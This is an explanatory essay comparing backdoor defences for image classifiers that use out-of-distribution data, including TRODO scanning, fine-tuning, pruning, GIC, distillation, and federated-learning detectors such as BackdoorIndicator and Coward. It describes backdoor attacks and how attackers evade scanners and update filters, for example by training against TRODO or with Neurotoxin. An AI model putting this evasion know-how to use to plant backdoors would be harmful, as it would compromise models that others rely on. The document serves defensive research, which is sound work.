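# Comparing backdoor defences that need out-of-distribution data, and what it costs to test them on many datasets

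## Backdoor attacks, defences and the data a defender is assumed to hold

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally until an input contains a pattern called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Many defences against backdoors need extra images to probe the model, retrain it, or decide how unusual a result must be to raise an alarm. Defenders often have no images of the kind the model was trained on, so some defences use other kinds of images, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. How well such a defence works depends partly on which images the tester chose, and testing it on many sets of images takes a lot of computing time.

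Most research on backdoors deals with image classifiers. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), illustrates the standard attack with a black square. The attacker stamps the square in the bottom right corner of some of the training images and changes their labels to "0". A network trained on the resulting mixture classifies ordinary images correctly but classifies any image with the square as "0". BadNets, the first backdoor attack on deep learning, works this way, and later attacks mostly vary the trigger, which here is the square. The Blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and WaNet warps each image slightly differently. Clean-label attacks leave the labels unchanged, so someone looking through the training set finds nothing mislabelled. Each attack produces a victim model, the model that carries the backdoor and that the defence has to deal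 with.

An attacker needs some influence over the training process, and Li and colleagues' survey describes three ordinary ways to get it. A user may download a poisoned dataset, have an outside platform train the model, or download a trained model. With each step in that list, the attacker gains control and the defender loses it. A defender who has a suspect dataset can clean it and train carefully, but one who has only a suspect model may have nothing to work with except its weights.

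### Measuring an attack and a defence

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that an attacker alters. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If an attacker puts the trigger on 5,000 of the training images and relabels them all "airplane", the poisoning rate is 10 percent. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rate by default.

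Suppose the victim model classifies 9,300 of the 10,000 untouched test images correctly, giving a clean accuracy (ACC) of 93 percent. The tester then stamps the trigger on the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes, and the model classifies 8,550 of them as airplanes, an attack success rate (ASR) of 95 percent. A defence has to be judged on both numbers. One that cuts the ASR to 2 percent and leaves ACC at 91 percent has worked, but one that cuts the ASR to zero and leaves ACC at 40 percent has ruined the model.

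The airplanes are left out because a model that labels a stamped airplane as an airplane is correct. *MARS* (2025), which presents a defence for federated learning (explained below), instead counts images of the target class in its ASR. In the example, if the repaired model still recognises all 1,000 stamped airplanes, its ASR under that convention is 1,180 out of 10,000, or 11.8 percent, instead of 2 percent. Before the repair, the two conventions differ by only half a point (95.5 against 95 percent), so the choice matters much more when a defence works well.

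ASR and ACC suit defences that produce a working model. Other defences only label cases as malicious or innocent, so testers measure the true positive rate (the share of malicious cases that the defence catches) and the false positive rate (the share of innocent cases that it flags).

### What defences do, and when

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the defences by the stage at which they act. Before training, a defender can clean the dataset. During training, the defender controls the procedure and can make it harder for the model to learn the trigger. After training, the defender has a finished model and can no longer change the data or procedure that produced it. Nearly 60 percent of the defences act after training and 33 percent during it.

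Defences also differ in their task. A scanner tests whether a trained model carries a backdoor. Purification changes the model's weights to remove the backdoor, either by cutting out neurons that seem tied to it or by training the model a little further on clean images (fine-tuning). Filtering discards suspicious training images, inputs to a running model or, in federated learning, contributions from participants. A scanner that is right about 90 percent of models cannot be ranked against a purification method that reduces the ASR to 2 percent, because they perform different tasks.

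### Federated learning

In federated learning many data owners train one model together without pooling their data. Training goes in rounds. A central server sends the current model to a selection of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, and the server averages the changes and adds the average to the shared model. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, write the step as

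$$w^{t} = w^{t-1} + \sum_{k} \frac{N_k}{N}\,\Delta w_k$$

where $w^t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $\Delta w_k$ is client $k$'s change, $N_k$ is the amount of data that client holds and $N$ is the total for the participating clients. Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, simulate a typical arrangement with 100 clients, of whom the server picks 10 at random each round.

In federated learning, a malicious client can train on triggered images and return a poisoned update, and averaging then puts the backdoor into the model every client receives. By design, the server sees weights but not images. Li and colleagues point out in *Coward* that a server without clean data from the clients' distribution cannot remove the backdoor by fine-tuning or pruning, and that it has no say in how clients train. It can dampen all the updates or try to filter out the bad ones. Filtering out unusual updates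 is difficult because honest clients hold very different data, so their updates look unusual too. With OOD images, the server can build its own test without clients having to share their data.

### The image datasets

Researchers in this area reuse a few public datasets, and the same dataset may be the training set in one experiment and the defender's extra data in another.

| Dataset | Contents |
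|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale, ten classes |
| EMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits in the style of MNIST |
| FashionMNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothing, in the format of MNIST |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers in Google Street View |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes |
| PubFig | Faces of public figures |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, ten classes of animals and vehicles |
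| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 images of the same size, 100 classes |
| STL-10 | Larger photographs in ten classes, nine of them shared with CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-1K | Over a million photographs, 1,000 classes |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels |
| CINIC-10 | 270,000 images of 32×32 pixels in CIFAR-10's ten classes, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |

### What data the defender holds

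Auxiliary data means any data that a defence needs beyond the model or the training set under inspection. Papers usually assume without further discussion that the defender has a clean set of images, and Abad and colleagues call this assumption standard. Wei and colleagues asked where such a set would come from, and classified the data first by whether the model saw it in training.

Seen data are clean images from the training set itself. They are in-distribution (ID), meaning that they come from the distribution the model learned. To get them, a defender has to inspect a poisoned training set by hand or run a filter over it, and either method may let poisoned images through. Wei and colleagues instead used their own record of which images they had poisoned. They acknowledge that their results for seen data are therefore an upper bound on how well a real defender would do.

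Unseen ID data come from the same source as the training set but were not used in training. Wei and colleagues set aside 5 percent of each training set for this purpose. An organisation that commissioned a model and kept some data back might have such a set, but someone who downloaded the model probably does not.

Synthetic data come from a generative model. Wei and colleagues classify these as OOD, but note that an advanced generator may produce images very close to the originals. External data come from another source, such as the web. For their experiments, they added a set of images with altered brightness to imitate pictures taken in different light. They gave every defence the same amount of auxiliary data, 5 percent of the original training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), so that any difference in results would reflect the kind of data and not the quantity. The results differed markedly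 between kinds of data.

The last case is the defender with no data, which covers two different situations. Some purification methods, such as CLP, are strictly data-free and need no auxiliary images. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner called TRODO and a variant, TRODO-Zero, for the case where "no data is available". TRODO-Zero needs no training data, but it does use images from Tiny ImageNet. It therefore belongs with the methods that use external data in the classification above, and a comparison that grouped it with CLP would be misleading. Strictly data-free purification would remove the need for auxiliary data, but Wei and colleagues note that such methods work against certain attacks and often struggle with other models or more sophisticated attacks.

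### What counts as out-of-distribution

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines two kinds of shift between sets of images. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the classes stay the same, so the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes while the relation of label to image $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Under semantic shift, the classes are new, and the two sets of labels do not overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the everyday examples of a vision system encountering its first bicycle (semantic shift) and having to work at night (covariate shift).

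Defence papers use "OOD" both for images of the model's own classes taken from another source and for images of other classes. Wei and colleagues built an external set of the first kind for CIFAR-10, using ImageNet photographs chosen to match its classes. They followed the method in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018), which was to find the ImageNet categories corresponding to each of the ten classes, draw 21,000 images per class and shrink them to 32×32 pixels. The match is good but not exact. Darlow and colleagues warn that the images are noisier and not always centred on their subject, and that the deer class includes some cows and goats. The set still covers the classes the model was trained on, so the model has a correct label to predict.

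The server in Li and Dai's defence needs images whose true labels lie outside the model's classes. For a CIFAR-10 model they suggest EMNIST or CIFAR-100, and they add that randomly generated noise would also work. Wei and colleagues' external set does not meet this requirement, because every image in it belongs to one of the model's classes. Mirzaei and colleagues' approach is closer to Li and Dai's. Tiny ImageNet shares concepts with CIFAR-10, so they distort its images harshly enough that they no longer resemble anything the model should recognise.

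The disagreement arises because the methods use the images differently. Fine-tuning retrains the model on its original task, so it needs images whose correct labels are among the model's classes. A scanner that looks for misplaced confidence needs images on which a clean model should have low confidence. Researchers who work on OOD detection, the separate problem of recognising unfamiliar inputs, would agree with Li and Dai. *COOkeD* (2025), for instance, treats an image with a familiar class but an unfamiliar look as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. By that standard, the external set for CIFAR-10 is not OOD.

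Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data and far-OOD data hardly do, but the boundary between them varies from paper to paper. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detection, near-OOD sets differ from the training set only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near for CIFAR-10, and MNIST and FashionMNIST are far. These labels depend on the training set, so FashionMNIST is near for a model trained on MNIST. *MultiOOD* (2024) reserves "near" for held-out classes of the same dataset and calls any other dataset "far", which would make CIFAR-100 far for CIFAR-10. Readers therefore need to check which definition is meant when a defence is said to work "with near-OOD data".

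A number would help, and the usual candidate is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers first used to judge how realistic generated images look. The tester feeds both sets of images to Inception, a network with prior training on ImageNet, and records the network's internal description of each image as a long vector. Each set then has an average vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which captures how the vectors spread around the average. The distance is

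$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when averages and spreads agree, and it grows as they part. From CIFAR-10, Mirzaei and colleagues measured 72 to Tiny ImageNet, 76 to STL-10, 92 to SVHN and 145 to FashionMNIST. Measured from MNIST, FashionMNIST moves from last place to first, at 67.

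FID ignores labels. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, while Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of its own, yet their FID scores differ by only four points. FID is therefore no guide to which images suit a method that requires classes absent from the training set. Computing it also requires images from both the training set and the candidate dataset. A tester who has the training set can easily do this and use FID to explain a result afterwards, but a defender who has only the model can't use it to choose a dataset.

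### Three uses of one dataset

A defence can use auxiliary data in three ways, which papers do not always distinguish. The images can be the method's input, either as training data for fine-tuning or as images that a scanner feeds to the suspect model. They can be used to set the threshold, the score above which the defence raises an alarm. They can also be used to tune settings such as the number of training steps or the strength of a distortion.

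TRODO uses Tiny ImageNet as its OOD data to scan a model, set the detection threshold and tune the scanner. The scanner alters OOD images slightly to raise the model's confidence in them, and a large rise points to a backdoor. To decide what counts as large, Mirzaei and colleagues run the same procedure on a model they know to be clean and set the threshold near the top of its scores. They also use the clean model to tune how far the scanner may alter an image, choosing the smallest change that raises the average confidence to 0.5.

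When a tester replaces Tiny ImageNet with another dataset in such a method, the input images, the threshold and the settings all change together. A drop in accuracy could mean that the new images are poor probes, in which case the defender would need other images, or that the threshold is wrong, in which case the defender would need only a better calibration. To separate the two causes, the tester has to change the images while holding the threshold and settings fixed, and then do the reverse, which multiplies the number of runs.

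## Scanning and repairing a trained model with out-of-distribution images

A defender with a downloaded model and some OOD images can use them to scan the model or to repair it.

### How TRODO scans a model

A classifier with ten classes gives each image ten probabilities that add up to one. The largest, which Mirzaei and colleagues call the ID-Score, is usually high for a familiar image. They assume that the model spreads its probability almost evenly for an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, so the ID-Score is close to 1/10. TRODO measures how easily small changes to an OOD image can raise this score.

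The scan begins by making the OOD images. TRODO applies three harsh distortions to each starting image in random order: an elastic warp, a rotation, and CutPaste, which copies a patch of the image to another place. The result keeps the colours and textures of the original but should no longer show a recognisable object. TRODO records the suspect model's ID-Score for each distorted image and then alters the pixels to push the score up. It does this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of searching for small changes that mislead a model. Each of ten steps works out which direction of change in every pixel would raise the score, and moves the image a little that way:

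$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{ID-Score}_f(x^{t})\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the suspect model, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a radius $\epsilon$. If $x_i^{*}$ is the altered version of image $x_i$ and $D$ is the set of OOD images, the model's signature is the average rise:

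$$S(f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\Big(\text{ID-Score}_f(x_i^{*}) - \text{ID-Score}_f(x_i)\Big)$$

The radius matters because a tiny change would move no model and a large one would make almost any model confident. Written as a formula, the rule for setting it on the clean model, or surrogate, $g$ is

$$\epsilon = \min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\text{ID-Score}_g(x+\delta) \ge 0.5$$

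To set the threshold $\tau$, Mirzaei and colleagues take 50 of the surrogate's scores, convert each rise $S_i$ to $-\log(1-S_i)$, and fit a normal distribution to the results. They choose $\tau$ so that the largest of 50 clean scores would stay below it with 95 percent probability, which puts it at about the 99.9th percentile of the fitted distribution. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and Tiny ImageNet, $\tau$ is 1.15, which corresponds to an average rise of 0.68.

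A made-up example with three images shows the calculation. For simplicity, both models start from the same scores.

| Image | Score before | Clean model, after | Suspect model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Average rise | | 0.35 | 0.75 |

On the logarithmic scale, the clean model scores $-\log(0.65) = 0.43$ and the suspect model $-\log(0.25) = 1.39$. Only the suspect model's score exceeds the threshold $\tau = 1.15$, so TRODO flags it. The conversion is easy to miss because the paper's pseudocode compares the plain average with $\tau$. That average can't exceed 1, since it is taken over differences between two probabilities, so comparing it with 1.15 would never flag any model.

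### Why a backdoor should make the rise larger

A backdoored model has learned to give one small pattern more weight than everything else in an image. Mirzaei and colleagues checked whether this holds for OOD images, including pure noise, by adding the attackers' triggers to them. The backdoored models' confidence rose much more than a clean model's did. A defender doesn't know the trigger, but the pixel search may find some other small change with a similar effect. The defender also doesn't have to guess the target class, because the ID-Score rises with confidence in any class. TRODO can therefore handle both all-to-one attacks, which have a single target class, and all-to-all attacks, in which the wrong label depends on the image's true class.

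Mirzaei and colleagues expect near-OOD images to work best because they lie closer to the boundaries between the model's classes, where a small change has more effect. In their tests, accuracy did depend heavily on the dataset.

Two papers from 2026 found related behaviour using other methods. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* studies backdoors that respond to a whole class of unfamiliar objects instead of an added pattern. Many of the poisoned models also tended to assign OOD images unrelated to the backdoor to the target class. *APEX* adds random noise to a model's internal activations rather than to the image. With enough noise, backdoored ResNet-18 models predicted the target class in the vast majority of trials. The effect was only partial in DeiT, a vision transformer, and it faded as the noise grew. TRODO is also less accurate on a vision transformer than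 on ResNet-18 (82.8 against 90.7 percent), although nobody has shown that the two results have the same cause.

Mirzaei and colleagues support the idea with two theorems about adversarial risk, the average amount by which a small change can raise a model's output $h$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\alpha}^{P}(h,w) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\alpha} h(w,x+\delta) - h(w,x)\Big] \approx \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\lVert\nabla_x h(w,x)\rVert$$

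Here $w$ is the model's weights, $P$ is the distribution of the images, and $\alpha$ is the largest change allowed. The approximation holds for very small changes.

The first theorem considers a shift in the training distribution that adds $s$ to all the moments of one order (averages are first-order moments) and leaves the other moments unchanged. If the model's higher derivatives do not vanish, the adversarial risk on the shifted data has a lower bound proportional to $|s|$. The second theorem concerns a model trained on $n$ clean examples and $m$ examples with a trigger $t$. For large $n$, its adversarial risk is at least proportional to $\frac{m}{n}\lVert t\rVert$, so more poisoned examples or a stronger trigger should make the model more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

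Neither theorem covers TRODO's setting. The first involves no backdoor and applies equally to clean models. Its bound also grows with distance from the training data, so it gives no reason to prefer near-OOD images to far ones. The second involves a backdoor, but it concerns risk on the training distribution, not on OOD images. It also holds only for linear models and a linear approximation of two-layer networks, both fitted by least squares to noiseless labels. Deep networks show a much weaker dependence on the amount of poison, with TRODO's average accuracy at 88.8 percent for a poisoning rate of 1 percent, 91.6 for 5 percent and 90.7 for 10 percent. The case for TRODO therefore rests on its experimental results.

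### What TRODO and TRODO-Zero need

TRODO makes its OOD images by distorting a few clean images from the model's training distribution, so they are close to the training data. When the defender has no such images, TRODO-Zero uses Tiny ImageNet instead. Mirzaei and colleagues tested both on ResNet-18 models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and PubFig. For each dataset they used 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones, 20 for each of eight attacks, so guessing would be right half the time. With one target class and standard training, TRODO classified 90.7 percent of the models correctly on average and TRODO-Zero 79.4 percent. On all-to-all attacks the figures were 87.5 and 79.2 percent.

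TRODO's accuracy varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. It classified every model correctly in the WaNet test on CIFAR-10, but only 68.1 percent in the MNIST test of SSBA, an attack that gives each image its own invisible trigger. An attacker who knows about TRODO can also train against it. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained all-to-all backdoors with an extra penalty to hide the rise in confidence, TRODO's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 75.9 percent.

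Even TRODO-Zero needs a validation set and a surrogate model. The validation set can be small. The default is about 1,000 images, and using a tenth as many lowers accuracy by only about two points. The surrogate is more demanding, because the defender has to train a clean model and repeat the training and tuning for each new architecture. The radius is 0.048 for ResNet-18 and 0.061 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and the threshold on the average rise is 0.68 and 0.60 respectively. The defender also needs full access to the suspect model's weights, because the pixel search depends on its gradients.

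The choice of validation set has much less effect on these settings. When Mirzaei and colleagues calibrated TRODO on ResNet-18 with FashionMNIST, SVHN, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the threshold stayed between 0.678 and 0.687 and the radius changed by about 3 percent. TRODO's accuracy still varies by many points between these four datasets, so most of that variation must come from how the scanned models respond to the images. The figures do not show whether a threshold chosen another way would recover the lost accuracy.

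Other scanners need less data. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), a forerunner, starts from an image of any class, or from noise, and searches for changes that make the model's neurons unusually active. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) needs no images and examines the classification head, the part of the model that turns internal features into class scores. These methods avoid having to choose a dataset, and a comparison of OOD-based scanners should include at least one as a baseline.

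### Repair by fine-tuning and pruning

Once a scanner has flagged a model, the defender can discard it or try to repair it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to better fit the labels of a small clean set. No image in the set carries the trigger, so fine-tuning stops reinforcing the backdoor but doesn't directly counteract it. If the images come from the original training set, the model already classifies nearly all of them correctly, so the weights barely change. Wei and colleagues found the Blended attack hard to remove by plain fine-tuning on such images.

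During fine-tuning, external images produce larger errors and therefore larger changes in the weights. Wei and colleagues think this explains why unseen data sometimes removes a backdoor that seen data leaves in place, because the weights move further from the values that encoded it. But the same weights also encode the model's useful knowledge. If the new images look different from those the model will be used on, fine-tuning adapts its features to the wrong images and clean accuracy falls.

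Some methods counter the backdoor more directly. SAU, for example, looks for perturbations that act like triggers, then trains the model to resist them. It builds these perturbations on the auxiliary images, so the choice of dataset still affects it.

Pruning defences use the auxiliary images to choose which neurons to remove. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since these may serve only the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest. ANP perturbs the neurons and learns a mask that removes the most sensitive ones. With external images, both methods can remove neurons the model needs. For example, a neuron that helps the model recognise a CIFAR-10 deer may stay inactive on images with different textures, and Fine-Pruning would then remove it along with the backdoor neurons. Wei and colleagues found that ANP and NPD, another method that makes limited changes to the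 weights, lost somewhat less clean accuracy on unseen data than fine-tuning did.

### Adjusting the images to suit the model

Wei and colleagues propose to change the auxiliary images before the repair begins. Their method, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), uses the victim model as a guide to what its training data looked like. The model is good at classifying images like those it learned from, so GIC alters each auxiliary image until the model classifies it with less error:

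$$\min_{g:\ \lVert g(x_i)-x_i\rVert_p \le \delta}\ \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_{\text{aux}}} \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

The function $g$ changes each image, $f$ is the victim model, $y_i$ is the image's correct label, $\ell$ is the classification error and $\delta$ limits how much an image may change. In the experiments, $g$ adds a separate pattern to each image, which is optimised over 100 steps and can change any pixel value by at most 0.1. Suppose a victim model trained on CIFAR-10 gives an ImageNet photograph of a lorry a probability of 0.55 for "truck". GIC might adjust the pixels until the probability reaches 0.95. The defender then fine-tunes or prunes the model with the adjusted photographs. Wei and colleagues report that this recovers part of the clean accuracy lost by using external images, with mixed effects on the ASR.

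GIC's search closely resembles TRODO's, since both alter images to raise the confidence of a model that may be backdoored. TRODO treats an easy rise in confidence as a sign of a backdoor, so GIC could in principle add something like the trigger to the images it is meant to improve. The labels limit this risk. If the backdoor's target is "airplane", a trigger-like pattern would increase the error on the lorry image and could reduce it only on images of airplanes. Wei and colleagues also rely on the limit $\delta$, and they report that the adjusted images do not show the characteristics of poisoned ones.

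Their theoretical argument covers a two-class model with a feature extractor $\phi$ and a linear classifier $W$. Let $M$ be the largest length that a feature vector can have, and let $x'$ be a training image for which the model has the same confidence $p$ as for the adjusted image. Then

$$\lVert\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\rVert^2 \le 4M^2 - \frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

At $p = 0.5$ the logarithm is zero and the bound is $4M^2$, which holds for any two vectors of length at most $M$. As confidence rises, the bound tightens, so the adjusted image's features must lie closer to those of the training image. However, the bound requires only that the two images have the same score under $W$, so it would also hold if $x'$ carried a trigger. It supports the claim that GIC brings the images closer to what the model learned, but it cannot show that they move towards the clean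 part of the training set.

GIC still needs auxiliary images that resemble the original ones to some degree, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Like fine-tuning, it also needs images correctly labelled with the model's classes.

### Distillation on unlabelled images

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, use the suspect model's own predictions instead of labels. Their method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model. The suspect model is the teacher, and the student is a partly randomised copy of it. If the images do not activate the backdoor, the student should pick up only the teacher's normal behaviour. The images can belong to any class, because the student is trained only on the teacher's response to them. For example, a picture of a fish has no correct label in CIFAR-10, but the teacher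 might give it a 50 percent chance of being a frog and 30 percent of being a bird, and these probabilities reflect how the teacher responds to shapes and colours.

The method first copies the teacher's weights into the student, then replaces a share of them with random values to break the link between trigger and target label while preserving most of what the model has learned. In ResNet-18, the share rises from 1 percent in the earliest layers to 27 percent in the last two blocks, and is 10 percent in the final classification layer. Pang and colleagues found that randomising early layers damaged ordinary recognition without breaking the link, whereas randomising deeper layers partly broke the link and kept recognition intact. With CIFAR-10 images, however, randomising about 20 percent of the weights in every layer gave nearly the same results as the gradual increase (an ASR of 3.9 percent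 against 3.7, and an ACC of 91.4 percent against 91.6), so the gradual increase matters less than this finding suggests.

In the second stage, teacher and student see the same images and the student's weights change to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. If $z_k$ is a model's raw score for class $k$, the softened probabilities and the quantity to minimise are

$$p_T[k] = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_k p^{\text{teacher}}_T[k]\,\log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}_T[k]}{p^{\text{student}}_T[k]}\Big]$$

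The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, and $\mathcal{L}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match. The full set of probabilities is especially useful with OOD images. When Pang and colleagues gave the student only the teacher's top label for each Tiny ImageNet picture, clean accuracy after the repair was 88.8 percent, compared with 91.1 percent with the full set.

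The tests used CIFAR-10 models and six attacks. Results are percentages, averaged over 14 models per attack. CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet each supplied 2,500 images. A fourth set, Tiny-ImageNet++, contained 20,000 images from 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Images used for distillation | Mean ASR | Mean ACC | ASR, Blended | ASR, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 97.2 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
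| CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 91.6 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| GTSRB | 18.0 | 82.6 | 6.7 | 83.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.3 | 91.1 | 61.8 | 7.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet++ | 9.7 | 92.0 | 11.9 | 22.6 |

Most of the backdoors became far weaker even when the student was trained only on traffic signs, although clean accuracy fell by ten points in that case. The best OOD dataset depended on the attack. Tiny ImageNet was the best of the three against WaNet and the worst against Blended, and GTSRB was the reverse. A tester who tried only one of these attacks would recommend a dataset that fails badly against the other.

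Pang and colleagues suggest that some OOD images resemble a trigger. Pictures from the web may contain faint noise like Blended's pattern, and the simple outlines of traffic signs may provoke the model's response to WaNet's warping. The teacher's predictions would then reflect some of the backdoor's behaviour, and the student would copy it. The finding that a poisoned class can attract OOD images in general is consistent with this explanation. If so, the tendency that TRODO exploits would harm distillation, and a dataset that is good for scanning a model could be a poor choice for repairing it. No experiment has tested this directly.

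Using more images does not reliably lower the attack success rate (ASR). As Pang and colleagues increased the number of Tiny ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++ images from 500 to 5,000, the ASR rose for Blended, WaNet and SIG, an attack whose trigger is a faint wave pattern. Variety seems to matter more, because with the total fixed at 2,000 images, the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes grew. The larger set's good average in the table may be due more to its 1,000 classes than to its 20,000 images.

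Distillation also depends on the auxiliary images being free of the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses patterns already common in ordinary images, so the backdoor can survive distillation on clean data. Its ASR stayed above 96 percent after distillation. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that poisoned distillation images can plant a backdoor in the student even when the teacher is clean, so a defender who distils with images from the web could introduce a new backdoor.

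## Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning with out-of-distribution data

Scanning and repair both start from a finished model. In federated learning, the server can act earlier because it receives updates every round and decides which ones enter the shared model. Clean images like the clients' would have to come from the clients, which would defeat the purpose of keeping their data private, so three defences use public images of other things instead. BackdoorIndicator and Coward use them to find poisoned updates, and TrojanDam uses them to make the shared model harder to poison.

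### Comparing updates without any images

A server can also work without images by comparing the updates with one another and discarding those that stand out. In *Coward*, Li and colleagues tested this approach when clients hold different kinds of data. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to produce uneven shares. The lower its parameter $\alpha$, the more each client's images come from a few classes. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the one malicious client did not stand out. Its updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients and pointed in an unremarkable direction. Honest clients with large, variable updates accounted for more of the false alarms.

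Detection can drop sharply as $\alpha$ falls. Flame, a defence that groups updates by direction, caught 97 percent of the malicious updates on CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.9$, 95 percent at 0.6 and 5 percent at 0.3. Attackers can also make their updates harder to detect by limiting the size of the updates or, as in the Neurotoxin attack, by changing only the weights that honest training rarely changes.

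In Li and Dai's BackdoorIndicator, the server alters the shared model before sending it out, then checks how each client's training affected that change. Li and colleagues call this proactive detection and describe BackdoorIndicator as the first such method for federated learning.

### How BackdoorIndicator works

The method relies on how two backdoors in the same model affect each other. Li and Dai found that a later backdoor helps preserve an earlier one if both have the same target label. They attribute this to any trigger being OOD for the network, since ordinary images of the target class don't contain it. Different triggers therefore tend to fall in the same region of its feature space. An attacker who ties one trigger to "airplane" also strengthens the link between the rest of that region and "airplane". Honest training doesn't strengthen this link, so an earlier backdoor fades.

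The server exploits this by planting a harmless backdoor of its own, called the indicator task. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server gives every image in its OOD set a random label from the model's classes. For a CIFAR-10 model, one EMNIST character might become a "frog" and the next an "airplane", with a tenth of the images in each class.
2. It trains the shared model briefly on these images and sends it to the selected clients.
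3. The clients train on their own data. A malicious client also trains on triggered images.
4. The server runs its OOD images through each returned model and counts how many still get their planted labels.

For client $k$ and class $c$, the score is

$$a_{k,c} = \frac{\text{images with planted label } c \text{ that client } k\text{'s model assigns to } c}{\text{all images with planted label } c}$$

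If the score for any class exceeds a threshold, the server discards the update and takes that class to be the attacker's target. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 95 percent in their analysis. Suppose the server has 1,000 images, 100 per class, and the attacker's target is "airplane". The malicious model might still assign 98 of the 100 images labelled "airplane" to that class, while an honest client's model might do so for only 60. The server doesn't have to know the trigger or guess the target, because its random labels cover every class.

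Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using a running mean and variance of the data. Training on handwritten characters would shift these statistics away from those that suit photographs. The server therefore saves the original statistics before planting, restores them before it sends out the model, and switches to the OOD statistics for the inspection. Coward uses the same procedure. When Li and colleagues left this procedure out, honest clients struggled to preserve what the server had planted, which made them much harder to tell from attackers.

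Li and Dai report that BackdoorIndicator consistently outperformed the defences they compared it with across a wide range of federated settings and attacks. Li and colleagues ran the method as a baseline for Coward, using 1,000 EMNIST images to protect a CIFAR-10 model. At $\alpha = 0.3$, BackdoorIndicator detected 93 percent of the malicious updates, far more than the defences that compare updates did, but it also flagged 31 percent of the honest ones.

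### Misplaced confidence in unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms to OOD prediction bias, the tendency of neural networks to assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. This bias can push an honest client's score above the threshold even if its model has retained nothing of the planted task. For example, if the model assigns 96 percent of all EMNIST images to "frog", it will also assign about 96 of the 100 images with the planted label "frog" to that class.

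To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues ran the inspection on models in which the server had planted no indicator task. Some honest clients still came close to the 95 percent threshold for a class, or exceeded it. Planting the task pushed more classes towards the threshold. It also made a client's favoured class keep changing between rounds, when it had stayed much the same without planting. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is the random labels, which can assign two nearly identical characters to different classes.

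The malicious client's model was also biased, assigning most of the OOD images to the attacker's target even without an indicator task, much as other researchers have found for semantic backdoors in finished models. Part of BackdoorIndicator's success may therefore come from this bias rather than the preserved task. The false alarms would then be hard to remove, because a strong bias produces the same high score in honest and malicious models.

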